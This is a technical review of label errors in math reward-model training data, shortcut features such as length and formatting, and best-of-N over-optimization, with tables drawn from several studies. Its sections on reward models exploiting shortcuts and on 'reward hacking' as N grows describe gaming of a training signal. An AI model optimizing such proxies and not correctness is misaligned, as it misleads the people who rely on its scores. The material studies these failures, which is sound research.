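Flaws became more common as problems became harder. On AIME, the general-purpose models produced more flaws than the math models, and even the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The share of flawed positives in a training set therefore depends on which models wrote the solutions, not only on how large those models are.

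Zheng and colleagues give exact rates. They collected solutions from twelve Qwen and Llama models and kept a label only if three experts agreed on the first wrong step or agreed that there was none. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a language model to judge three models' solutions to DAPO-Math, a set of training problems.

| Source | Problems | Judge | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
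|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K | Human experts | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH | Human experts | 18.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | Human experts | 32.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH | Human experts | 51.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | DAPO-Math | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |

The experts' rates may be somewhat low, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which the experts failed to agree, about 30 percent of the total. Among the remaining solutions, the first three experts agreed far more often on sound ones than on flawed ones, so the discarded solutions probably included many flawed ones. But some of the disagreements would have been about where the first error was rather than whether there was one.

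Ding and colleagues' rates may be too high, because they report that many language models judge solutions too harshly and flag harmless things such as an unsimplified fraction. Still, they too found that flaws were most common on problems the model rarely solved. When they trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with answer checks as the reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers that came from flawed solutions stayed near 30 percent.

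### Right answers that come from memory

Mang and colleagues studied why invalid reasoning so often reaches right answers. They sorted 131 cases from a 4-billion-parameter model into six types of flaw. In the most common type, with 34 cases, the model ignored a condition that happened to hold, for example by dividing by x without checking that x wasn't zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, the model tested a few examples and declared a general rule, and in 18 it made an unproven assumption that turned out to fit. In 15, the error had no effect on the answer.

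The remaining 21 were "miracle steps", in which the model writes several confused or failed steps and then suddenly states the right result. To see where these results came from, the team made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among these 64 for 83 percent of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent of problems with other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized many of these answers before the training they studied, but they note that this evidence is only correlational.

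Stronger models also produced flawed positives. The test used 32 problems on which the small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 got 29 of them right, four with flawed reasoning, and o4-mini got 25 right, 12 with flawed reasoning. Because the problems were selected for this difficulty, these rates are weak evidence about ordinary training data.

### Why another study finds almost no flaws

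By contrast, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that answers and reasoning almost never differed in correctness on MATH-500 for any model they tested. They attribute this to the large number of possible answers to a math problem, which means that invalid reasoning rarely reaches the right one. But a model choosing the better of two responses can guess right half the time, and even strong models gave flawed reasons for 20 to 30 percent of their right choices.

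Part of the conflict comes from how hard the problems are for each model. If invalid reasoning reaches the right answer 10 percent of the time, Ye and colleagues' formula implies that a model that reasons validly on 95 percent of attempts gets only 0.5 percent of its right answers through invalid reasoning, while a model that reasons validly on half of its attempts gets 9 percent that way. A strong model could therefore have almost no flawed solutions among its right answers on the same problems where the older models in *ProcessBench* had many.

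The studies also define errors differently. The experts in *ProcessBench* counted a missing justification as an error, whereas the annotators in the AIME study ignored minor slips. Of the 131 flaws in the "miracle steps" study, 49 were either ignored conditions that happened to hold or errors that didn't affect the answer. A lenient grader might accept all 49, which would reduce the total by more than a third.

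The choice of judge may also matter. Wang, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare each solution with a reference solution, while *ProcessBench* relied on human experts. But the choice of judge can't explain everything, because Mang and colleagues used the same Gemini model and prompted it to look for particular flaws. On AIME 2024, their small model reached the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58 percent of problems. Gemini accepted the reasoning behind at least one right answer on only 27 percent of problems.

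A large range of possible answers prevents fewer lucky guesses than it seems to, because models don't guess at random. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess would be right one time in a thousand. But without any reasoning, the small model had the right answer among its top 64 candidates for 33 to 73 percent of problems, depending on the dataset.

The low rate is therefore credible for strong models on problems that are easy for them, and the high rates are credible for weaker models or harder problems. Reward-model training tends to be closer to the second case, because developers discard problems that the generating model always solves.

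### What these errors do to preference pairs

False negatives do the most damage on easy problems. Suppose that a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, and that the checker rejects a fraction ρ− of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. The share of rejected solutions that are in fact right is

p × ρ− / (p × ρ− + 1 − p)

Since every accepted solution is right under these assumptions, this is also the expected share of pairs that compare two right solutions. The table's values are calculated from the formula, not measured. Its three error rates cover the range that Huang and colleagues found, and the middle one is close to the rate implied by *TinyV*.

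| Attempts that are right | ρ− = 5% | ρ− = 10% | ρ− = 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| 60% | 7% | 13% | 25% |
| 90% | 31% | 47% | 66% |

At a 10 percent error rate, nearly half of the negative examples from an easy problem are right, as in the earlier AceMath example.

The filter for mixed results doesn't remove the worst cases. If all six attempts at the kennel problem reach 147, but a string-matching checker rejects one because it ends in "147.0", the problem passes the filter and produces five pairs. The mathematics can be identical in all of them, so the only thing a reward model can consistently learn from them is to prefer "147" to "147.0".

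If errors were independent and ρ− were 10 percent, the checker would accept all six solutions for 53 percent (0.9⁶) of the problems that the model always solves. The other 47 percent would pass the filter, and every one of their pairs would compare two right solutions. Suppose that the model always solves half of the problems in a dataset and succeeds on half of its attempts at the rest. If every problem that passed the filter had equal weight, about 39 percent of the training signal would come from pairs in which both solutions are right.

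These errors cluster by problem, though. If a reference contains words that the checker can't interpret, the checker may reject every right solution, and the problem drops out. In Xu and colleagues' data, the 87,000 wrongly rejected solutions belonged to about 40,000 problems, an average of 2.2 of the four solutions per affected problem. If errors were independent and occurred at a 10 percent rate, the average would be about 1.2, even on problems that the model always solves.

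Because the checker's errors cluster, they affect fewer problems than the calculation that assumes independence suggests. In this dataset, the checker rejected a right solution on 16 percent of problems. But a problem can produce pairs only if the checker rejected at least one of its solutions, and 42 percent of the problems with a rejection had a right solution rejected. Some problems with a rejection produced no pairs because the checker rejected all four solutions, so the affected share of usable problems could be higher or lower than 42 percent.

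Clustering also makes the remaining bad pairs more harmful. A problem stays in the data when some of its right solutions use a form that the checker recognizes and others don't. The pairs then favor the recognized form every time, so their effects don't average out. Yang et al. and Liu et al. both mixed solutions from several models. If those models format their answers differently, mixing them may add to the problem, and a reward model could learn to prefer one model's style.

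On hard problems, most label errors are in the chosen solutions. At a 10 percent success rate, only about 1 percent of rejected solutions are right, but up to half of the chosen ones may be flawed if the rates for Omni-MATH apply. Many pairs then contain two flawed solutions, only one of which reaches the right answer. These pairs are labeled correctly by final answer, but training on them can't teach the reward model to recognize valid reasoning, because neither solution is valid throughout.

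Problems of medium difficulty therefore have the cleanest labels. A developer can also find the most suspicious cases without collecting new labels. When the checker accepts five of six solutions to a problem, the one it rejects is worth checking again.

### A measurement that would settle the rates

The existing studies measure different errors on different problems, with solutions from different models, so their rates can't simply be added up. To find the label error rates for a particular reward model, researchers would have to audit its training data. They could group the problems by success rate and answer type, then check a sample of accepted and rejected solutions from each group.

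Experts would solve each problem before seeing its reference answer, which neither GPT-4o nor the *ProcessBench* experts did. They would then record separately whether the reference is right, whether the solution's answer is right and whether its reasoning is valid. They would judge the reasoning by both a strict and a lenient standard, since much of the disagreement between studies may come from which standard they used. They would also need to read all six solutions to each problem, because one solution per problem can't show whether errors cluster.

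Measuring a 5 percent error rate to within 1 percentage point would take about 1,800 independent solutions, and more if errors cluster. That is a lot of labeling, but it is feasible, since *ProcessBench* already contains expert labels for 3,400 solutions.

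## What the trained reward model responds to

Even when the labels are accurate, a reward model may learn to score something other than correctness. On the kennel problem, the solution that reaches 147 is valid, but it may also be shorter than the other solution, put its answer in a box or come from a stronger language model. The reward model's scores could depend on any of these features.

### How a shortcut gets into the scores

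*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a paper on human preference data, points out that if 80 percent of the chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can reach 80 percent accuracy by counting tokens. The paper calls length, bold type and stock opening phrases artifacts because they don't depend on the prompt.

If the longer solution is correct in 80% of pairs, a reward model that uses only length minimizes its Bradley-Terry loss by scoring the longer solution log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 points higher. This reduces the average loss from 0.693 to 0.500 without any assessment of the mathematics. The shortcut also slows the learning of everything else. Training changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking. This quantity averages 0.5 at the start and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 once the model has learned the shortcut.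 The training signal for recognizing valid reasoning is therefore about a third weaker, but it doesn't disappear, because the model still misranks the pairs in which the shorter solution is right.

A shortcut that always predicts the label is worse than one that sometimes fails. If every right solution in the data had a boxed answer and no wrong one did, no number of pairs could show whether the box or the reasoning determined the label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove this for any artifact that correlates perfectly with quality.

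### Removing the question, the numbers or the steps

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, altered the input of four trained reward models to find out which parts affected their scores. Two were Skywork-o1 process reward models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, a process and an outcome reward model, were built on Llama 3.1 8B. For the process reward models, the researchers used the score of the final step.

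They first had the smallest model score 32 solutions to each question from four problem sets, before and after each change to the question or solution, and measured the absolute difference between the two scores. Of the cuts, removing the question changed the scores least, and removing every step except the boxed answer changed them most. Removing half of the steps had an intermediate effect, which was larger when it was the last half. When they kept the solution and altered the question, swapping in a question from another problem had a moderate effect, and replacing the question's numbers with random ones had a larger effect, particularly on GSM8K. They didn't reorder the steps, so the study doesn't test whether their order matters.

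The rankings followed a similar pattern. Removing the question kept the order of the solutions closest to the original, while removing the first half of the steps disturbed it much more. Xu and colleagues then used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama models among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets, in percent. (Two averages for the larger Skywork model differ from the printed ones, which don't match the individual scores.)

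| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama outcome model | Llama process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

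Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly score whether a solution is coherent, and that people overestimate how much the models understand the problem. The last row suggests that the scores do depend on the question, however. With the wrong question, both Llama models did slightly worse than no selection. If their scores didn't depend on the question, they would have picked the same solutions as with the right one.

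A simpler explanation for the small effect of removing the question is that solutions usually restate it. "The three Shepherds eat 3 × 5 = 15 kg a day" repeats the number of dogs, their breed and their ration, so a reader who hasn't seen the kennel problem can still check most of the work. For AceMath, Liu and colleagues collected fine-tuning solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger relative of the model whose solutions the Skywork models ranked. They kept solutions in a uniform format, which could include an opening summary of the question.

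Even a perfect scorer would show much of this pattern. Xu and colleagues define the ideal reward as the probability that a solution is correct given the question:

r*(x, y) = P(y is correct | x)

Without the question, a reward model's best estimate of whether a solution is right is an average over the questions the solution might be answering. That average stays close to the original score if the solution restates its question. Changing the numbers in the question makes a right solution wrong, so its score should fall sharply. A large difference in that test is therefore a sign that the model checks the solution against the question. The study reports only absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the scores moved in the right direction.

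The question still helps the reward model catch misreadings. The arithmetic in "The two Shepherds eat 2 × 5 = 10 kg a day" is correct but doesn't match the kennel described in the question, and the solution alone doesn't reveal the mismatch. Removing the question lowered the Llama outcome model's score by 6.1 points on GSM8K but only 2.4 on MATH500, possibly because word problems leave more room for misreading.

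Two results are less consistent with a perfect scorer. The small Skywork model reacted more to changed numbers than to a different question, although both make a right solution wrong. It may compare numbers only when the question and solution seem related. The Llama outcome model kept nearly three quarters of its gain when the question, the first half of the steps or the last half was removed. If it worked by finding a particular mistake, removing the half that contains it should often hide it. A feature spread throughout the text, such as fluency or the choice of method, would survive any of these cuts. But an early mistake can also leave wrong numbers in later steps, so this is only weak evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

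The large change when only the boxed answer remained suggests that the model doesn't judge solutions by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. This agrees with Uesato and colleagues' explanation that recognizing correct steps is easier than working out the answer. But a bare answer looks unlike a normal solution, which alone might make the score unreliable.

### Tests on unfamiliar problems and solutions

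A reward model that relies on a shortcut should fail on data where the shortcut no longer correlates with correctness. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, built 257,584 pairs of right and wrong solutions from OpenMathInstruct-1, a collection of solutions by the Mixtral-8x7B model to GSM8K and MATH training problems. They trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs with the usual pairwise loss, and a second with an additional loss on its internal representations. The additional loss makes the representation at a point in the right solution more similar to that at a later point in the same solution, and less similar to that at a point in the wrong one.

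AUROC is the probability that a random right solution scores higher than a random wrong one. The additional loss raised it by about 0.05 and 0.09 on the two familiar test sets and by an average of 0.04 on five others (algebra222, GSM-Hard, ASDiv, MAWPS and SVAMP). Both models were trained on the same labels, so the usual loss had failed to extract some of the transferable information in those labels. AUROC also compares solutions to different problems, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't train a model to do, so it may understate how well either model chooses between solutions to the same problem.

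Nath and colleagues then trained a policy with each reward model. With the usual one, accuracy rose from 75.9 to 79.3 percent on GSM8K but fell on three of the five unfamiliar sets: from 93.5 to 91.6 on MAWPS, from 79.6 to 78.5 on SVAMP and from 77.7 to 77.4 on ASDiv. With the other, accuracy rose on all seven sets, though by only 0.1 points on MAWPS. Both runs used the same problems and settings, so the narrow range of training problems can't by itself explain why the first policy transferred worse.

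They also tested whether solutions resembled right ones in general. They averaged the second model's representations of all the chosen training solutions, then discarded any new solution whose representation pointed away from this average at any token. On MATH, this raised the accuracy of majority voting from 55.6 to 59.6 percent. The filter removed about 66 percent of solutions and raised the share of right ones from 40 to 52 percent, which implies that it also discarded more than half of the right solutions. Resemblance to the average chosen solution is therefore some evidence that a solution is right, but a crude test.

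Two benchmarks based on MATH500 show how the style of the solutions can matter. For each problem, RewardBench pairs a right solution written by a person with one wrong solution from GPT-4. Human solutions are usually shorter and less detailed, so a reward model may be able to tell the two apart without checking the math. RewardMATH combines a GPT-4 rewrite of the right solution with nine wrong solutions from language models.

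Accuracy drops from one benchmark to the other partly because each correct solution is compared with more incorrect solutions. The last column below accounts for this by raising the RewardBench accuracy to the ninth power, which assumes the nine comparisons are independent and no harder than the original one. The other figures come from the AceMath paper, which took some of them from the RewardMATH paper.

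| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | RewardMATH (%) | Expected with nine rivals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 20.5 | 89 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 94.4 | 17.2 | 60 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 94.9 | 37.3 | 62 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 78.5 | 51.3 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 96.0 | 68.5 | 69 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 92.6 | 57.8 | 50 |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 97.1 | 68.9 | 77 |

The comparisons aren't independent, because a right solution with an unusually low score loses to many rivals at once. This should raise the actual result above the expected one, which makes ArmoRM's 20.5 percent more striking. Its near-perfect RewardBench score probably depended heavily on differences between human and machine writing. The Skywork-o1 model did far better than expected. Liu and colleagues suggest that it does poorly on RewardBench because human solutions leave out reasoning steps.

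The reward models trained on pairs of right and wrong machine-written solutions held up best, which supports using checked answers. But Math-Shepherd's labels also came from reference answers, through sampled continuations, and it did little better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. A low score on a changed benchmark therefore doesn't show that the labels were wrong, and a model can score well on a familiar benchmark without having learned to recognize valid solutions.

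*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often top-ranked reward models from RewardBench scored a wrong solution above the dataset's worked solution. The best, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, did this on 3.11 percent of GSM8K test problems and 2.76 percent of a sample of 4,919 MetaMathQA problems. These percentages appear to be out of all problems, including those the language model solved correctly. The base model in the paper's experiments solves 76 percent of GSM8K. If it wrote the solutions at that accuracy, about 13 percent of its wrong solutions scored above the worked solution.

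### Learning from web pages without correctness labels

Fan, Li and colleagues at Harvard, Cornell and Microsoft Research trained reward models without right-wrong labels in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (March 2026). They cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each as the prompt and the rest as the chosen response. The rejected responses were the continuations of the other passages in the same batch, so a batch of 32 passages gave 992 comparisons for the Bradley-Terry loss.

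A 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on 11 million tokens gained up to 16.1 points on the math part of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. These are peak gains during training, and finding the peak requires a labeled benchmark. When the researchers split the text only between sentences, the math gain was 4.6 points. They think that allowing splits within sentences kept more neighboring passages from the same page together in a batch, so the rejected continuations were on the same topic and harder to rule out.

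They also trained two Llama policies using a 7-billion-parameter version, built on a Qwen model, as the reward. They compared it with the same Qwen model, given an untrained scoring head, and with two Skywork reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs.

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH (%) | 3B policy, GSM8K (%) | 8B policy, MATH (%) | 8B policy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
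| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained scoring head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B, curated preferences | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B, curated preferences | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained model is competitive with the Skywork models here, but the untrained head accounts for 13.1 of its 15.2-point gain in the first column. Training on web text added 0.7 to 2.1 points. The policy may have gained the rest by learning to present its answers better, as may also happen with random rewards. In best-of-N selection, the Skywork models were stronger in most settings, but the web-trained model beat at least one of them in several, including on MATH500.

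The additional gains still need an explanation, because the training data didn't mark any answer as right or wrong. The model learned which continuation fits a given text. Wrong solutions often contradict the question or their own earlier steps, so a model that detects poor fit can reject many of them. This is close to what Xu and colleagues call consistency, and it shows that a reward model can get better at choosing right answers without learning to check a proof.

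But these results don't show that correctness labels are unnecessary. A common mistake can fit its context as well as a correct statement does, and only a label or a check of the reasoning would reveal it. Fan and colleagues also didn't measure what labels add by training the same starting model on right-wrong pairs. They did find that web training works well as preparation. A Llama model trained on curated human and AI preferences gained 10.4 points on RewardBench 2 with the web stage first, and 6.5 points without it.

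### Making shortcuts less useful

One remedy is to mix solutions from several language models, as in AceMath-RM's training data, but this can create another shortcut, which is to recognize the model that wrote a solution. Suppose half the solutions come from a strong model that succeeds 80 percent of the time and half from a weak one that succeeds 20 percent of the time. In 64 percent of the right-wrong pairs, the strong model wrote the right solution and the weak model wrote the wrong one. The reverse is true in 4 percent, and one model wrote both solutions in the other 32 percent. A scorer that always prefers the strong model would get the 64 percent right and, by guessing, half of the 32 percent. Its accuracy would be 80 percent, the same as the token counter's. Pairing solutions from the same model would remove this cue but leave fewer pairs.

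AceMath-72B-RM did well on RewardMATH, but so did Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, whose training solutions came from a narrower range of models. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version on solutions from a single model, so the benefit of using varied models is plausible but unmeasured.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues added training comparisons that use responses written for other prompts. A response to the actual prompt is labeled better than one written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts are labeled a tie. Long or neatly formatted text therefore appears among the losing responses as well as the winning ones. Training on the added comparisons raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.61 to 84.15 percent. But wrong math solutions are usually on topic, so a model could get all the added comparisons right by checking the topic and still score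 the longer of two on-topic solutions higher.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, leave style differences in the pairs and teach the reward model to disregard them. Before choosing, the model writes a list of the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decorative formatting normally count as immaterial. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both responses and picks a winner. To create training examples, a larger model wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, so it couldn't base them on some other surface feature.

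In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward is a product:

R = R_out × R_align

R_out is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. R_align measures how well the stated differences and criteria match a list of reference evidence. A right choice with no matching evidence gets no reward.

| Training | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Right choices without matching evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
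| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Reward for the right choice only | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Full method | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

The middle row is the most direct evidence that training on verdicts alone can encourage shortcuts. Accuracy rose on RewardBench while the rate of unsupported right choices nearly doubled. Accuracy fell on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways the judgment. The full method's 5.1 percent is less impressive than it looks, because training rewarded the method for matching this kind of evidence and a language model wrote the references. Most of the results also concern general preferences, not math. On the math part of RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.9 percent, well below the best competing model's 86.4 percent.

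### An experiment to separate validity from shortcuts

Xu and colleagues changed the numbers in a question at random, so none of their solutions was right for the new question. A more informative test would use two versions of each problem and a right solution to each. Version A of the kennel problem has three Shepherds and the answer 147. Version B has four Shepherds and the answer 182. Their solutions, a and b, use the same wording. The reward model scores both solutions under both questions, and researchers calculate

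D = [r(A, a) − r(A, b)] − [r(B, a) − r(B, b)]

If a feature of solution a raises its score by the same amount whatever the question, that amount appears in both brackets and cancels. Any constant that the model adds to all scores for one question also cancels. A model that ignores the question gives D = 0, and one that gives a higher score to the solution that fits each question gives a positive D. The variants would be easy to produce, since GSM-Symbolic already generates versions of GSM8K problems with new numbers.

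A positive D could still come from matching the numbers in the question with those in the solution. Another solution to version A would test for this: "3 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 19 kg a day, and 19 × 7 = 133." It uses the right numbers and its arithmetic is correct, but it gives each breed the other's ration. To reject it, the model has to relate each number to what it stands for. Changing a number in a right solution is a weaker test, because that usually breaks the solution's own arithmetic. AceMath-7B-RM's low false-positive rate on such altered solutions could therefore come from checking only whether the solution is consistent with itself.

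To find out what a reward model learns from the labels, researchers would also have to control the training data. They could train one model on pairs in which the longer solution is right 80 percent of the time, and another on the same solutions rewritten so that length carries no information. They would then test both models on three sets of pairs, in which the longer solution is right 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time. A model that simply preferred the longer solution would score 80, 50 and 20 percent, while a model that had learned validity would score about the same on all three. In a final set, each pair would contain a valid and a flawed solution that both reach the correct answer, 147, because only such pairs can separate recognizing valid reasoning from predicting the result of the answer check.

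## What happens when the highest-scoring solution is chosen

A larger sample gives best-of-N more correct solutions to choose from, but also more wrong ones that the reward model scores too highly. For this reason, OpenAI's GSM8K verifier lost accuracy beyond 400 samples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect, called over-optimization, more generally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a high-quality reward model in place of people and optimized outputs against less reliable reward models. As the scores from the less reliable models rose, the outputs improved at first and then got worse.

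Best-of-N solves a math problem when the highest-scoring right solution in the sample outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. The result therefore depends on extreme scores, which have little effect on measures of average accuracy.

### Perfect and nearly perfect rankings

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair of solutions correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. Like the answer checker, it fails only when all N solutions are wrong, in which case no selector could succeed.

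Random label errors shrink the gaps between scores, which doesn't affect best-of-N but can slow reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores barely differ can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one.

A nearly perfect ranking comes with no guarantee. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the accuracy of best-of-N as

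V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

A solution's rank among all the solutions the language model might write is u, so a solution with u = 0.99 outscores 99 percent of them. Q(u) is the share of solutions at that rank that are right, and N × u^(N−1) is the probability density of the chosen solution's rank. The chosen solution comes from the top 1 percent of scores 8 percent of the time when N = 8 and 47 percent of the time when N = 64.

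Suppose that one reward model's share of right solutions rises steadily with rank, so that Q(u) = u. Suppose that a second reward model is identical except that every solution in its top 1 percent is wrong. The table shows the accuracy the formula gives for each.

| Samples (N) | Accuracy with Q(u) = u | Accuracy with a wrong top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 8 | 89% | 81% |
| 64 | 98% | 51% |
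| 256 | 99.6% | 8% |

On a benchmark that compares one right solution with one wrong one, the two reward models would score 83 and 81 percent, a difference a developer could easily attribute to chance. But when choosing among 256 samples, one model almost always picks a right solution and the other almost always picks a wrong one.

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy can fall only if Q falls somewhere, and that it can't change direction more often than Q does. An extra sample changes the result only when it outscores the current winner, so only the part of Q above the winner's score matters. A defect in the top 0.1 percent of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so a test with 100 samples can't rule out such a defect.

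### Four patterns as N grows

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the statistics of extreme values to work out when accuracy rises and when it falls. Going from one sample to two depends only on ordinary comparisons. If a fraction p of solutions is right, and a random right solution outscores a random wrong one with probability q, accuracy with two samples is

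p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

This exceeds p whenever q is above one half. For very large N, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong solutions have the higher extreme scores. Either can happen with q above or below one half, which gives four combinations.

If both groups of scores are Gaussian, their means (μc for right solutions and μw for wrong ones) determine the first step, and their standard deviations (σc and σw) determine the long run. In this section, σ is a standard deviation, not the logistic function. The last column of the table shows how often each combination occurred in the real reward scores that Yano and colleagues collected.

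| Accuracy as N grows | Higher mean | Larger standard deviation | Share of real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Right solutions | Right solutions | 18% |
| Rises, then falls | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | 71% |
| Falls, then rises | Wrong solutions | Right solutions | 1% |
| Falls throughout | Wrong solutions | Wrong solutions | 10% |

The second row describes a reward model that prefers right solutions on average but is less consistent about wrong ones. It gives most wrong solutions low scores and a few of them very high scores. To estimate when those few take over, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the highest of n Gaussian scores grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 log n). The two maxima are equal when

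μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n)

Solving for n gives the crossover:

n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

With σc = 1 and σw = 1.5, a mean gap of 1.5 puts the crossover n* at exp(4.5), or about 90 samples. A gap of 1 puts it at exp(2), or about 7, and a gap of 2 puts it at almost 3,000. Small changes in the scores can therefore move the crossover from a sample size that developers routinely use to one that few would ever reach.

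The formula is a leading-order estimate, which keeps only the largest term. It also does not account for how many of the solutions are right. The next table shows the accuracy calculated numerically from the full Gaussian distributions, for a gap of 1.5 when half of the solutions are right.

| Samples (N) | 1 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 90 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% | 76% | 74% | 69% | 51% |

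Accuracy peaks near 12 samples and does not lose all of its gain until about 1,000, so n* = 90 matches neither point. Yano and colleagues report that n* agrees well with the best sample size in their own simulations, but they describe n* as a scale rather than the exact optimum.

Even when a reward model's failure rate approaches zero as the number of samples N grows, it falls slowly. If each sample is right with probability p, a perfect selector fails with probability (1 − p)^N, which is about 3 in 100,000 for p = 0.1 and N = 100. Yano and colleagues show that with Gaussian scores, an imperfect selector's failure rate falls only roughly as a power of N.

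### Which label errors move the crossover

If label noise halves every score, it also halves the gap between the means and the difference between the standard deviations, but n* and the ranking stay the same.

Noise can also add an unpredictable error to each score. Suppose it adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores of both right and wrong solutions. In the example with a gap of 1.5, the two standard deviations grow from 1 and 1.5 to 1.41 and 1.80. The chance that a right solution outscores a wrong one drops from 80 to 74 percent. But n* rises from 90 to about 1,700 because the standard deviations are now closer together, so a late crossover doesn't show that a reward model is good.

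Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a checker accepts wrong solutions that share some feature, the reward model may learn to score them highly, which stretches the upper tail of the score distribution for wrong solutions. In the same example, raising σw from 1.5 to 2 lowers n* from 90 to about 3.

False negatives would have a different effect. A reward model trained with a checker that rejects decimals may score some right solutions too low. This increases σc, the standard deviation of right solutions' scores, which makes the formula predict a later crossover. But the extra spread is in the lower tail, where it can't help a right solution win, because best-of-N depends only on the upper tail.

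### Real scores with up to 8,192 samples

For their tests on real scores, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection with 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, and sets of formal proofs and programming tasks. Six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2 scored the solutions.

In summary statistics for three sets of math solutions, right solutions had the higher mean score in all 18 combinations of solution set and reward model, and wrong solutions had the larger variance in 16. But a larger variance among wrong solutions doesn't mean that accuracy falls at any practical N. On GSM8K solutions by Llama 3 8B, the statistics for one Skywork reward model imply a crossover at roughly 120 samples. On MATH solutions by Pythia 12B, another Skywork model's standard deviations for right and wrong solutions are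 so close that the crossover would take an astronomically large number of samples.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of four of the reward models. The last three columns cover only the problems with what the paper calls reward hacking, a rise followed by a fall.

| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Hacked, N = 32 | Hacked, N = 8,192 | Hacked, N = 8,192 with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
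| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Allen AI Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

Averaged over all problems, more samples still helped at 8,192. On one group of problems, selection was far worse than with 32 samples, but gains on other problems more than made up for these losses. The researchers picked out this group because of the hacking, so its figures show how severe the damage can be, not how common it is.

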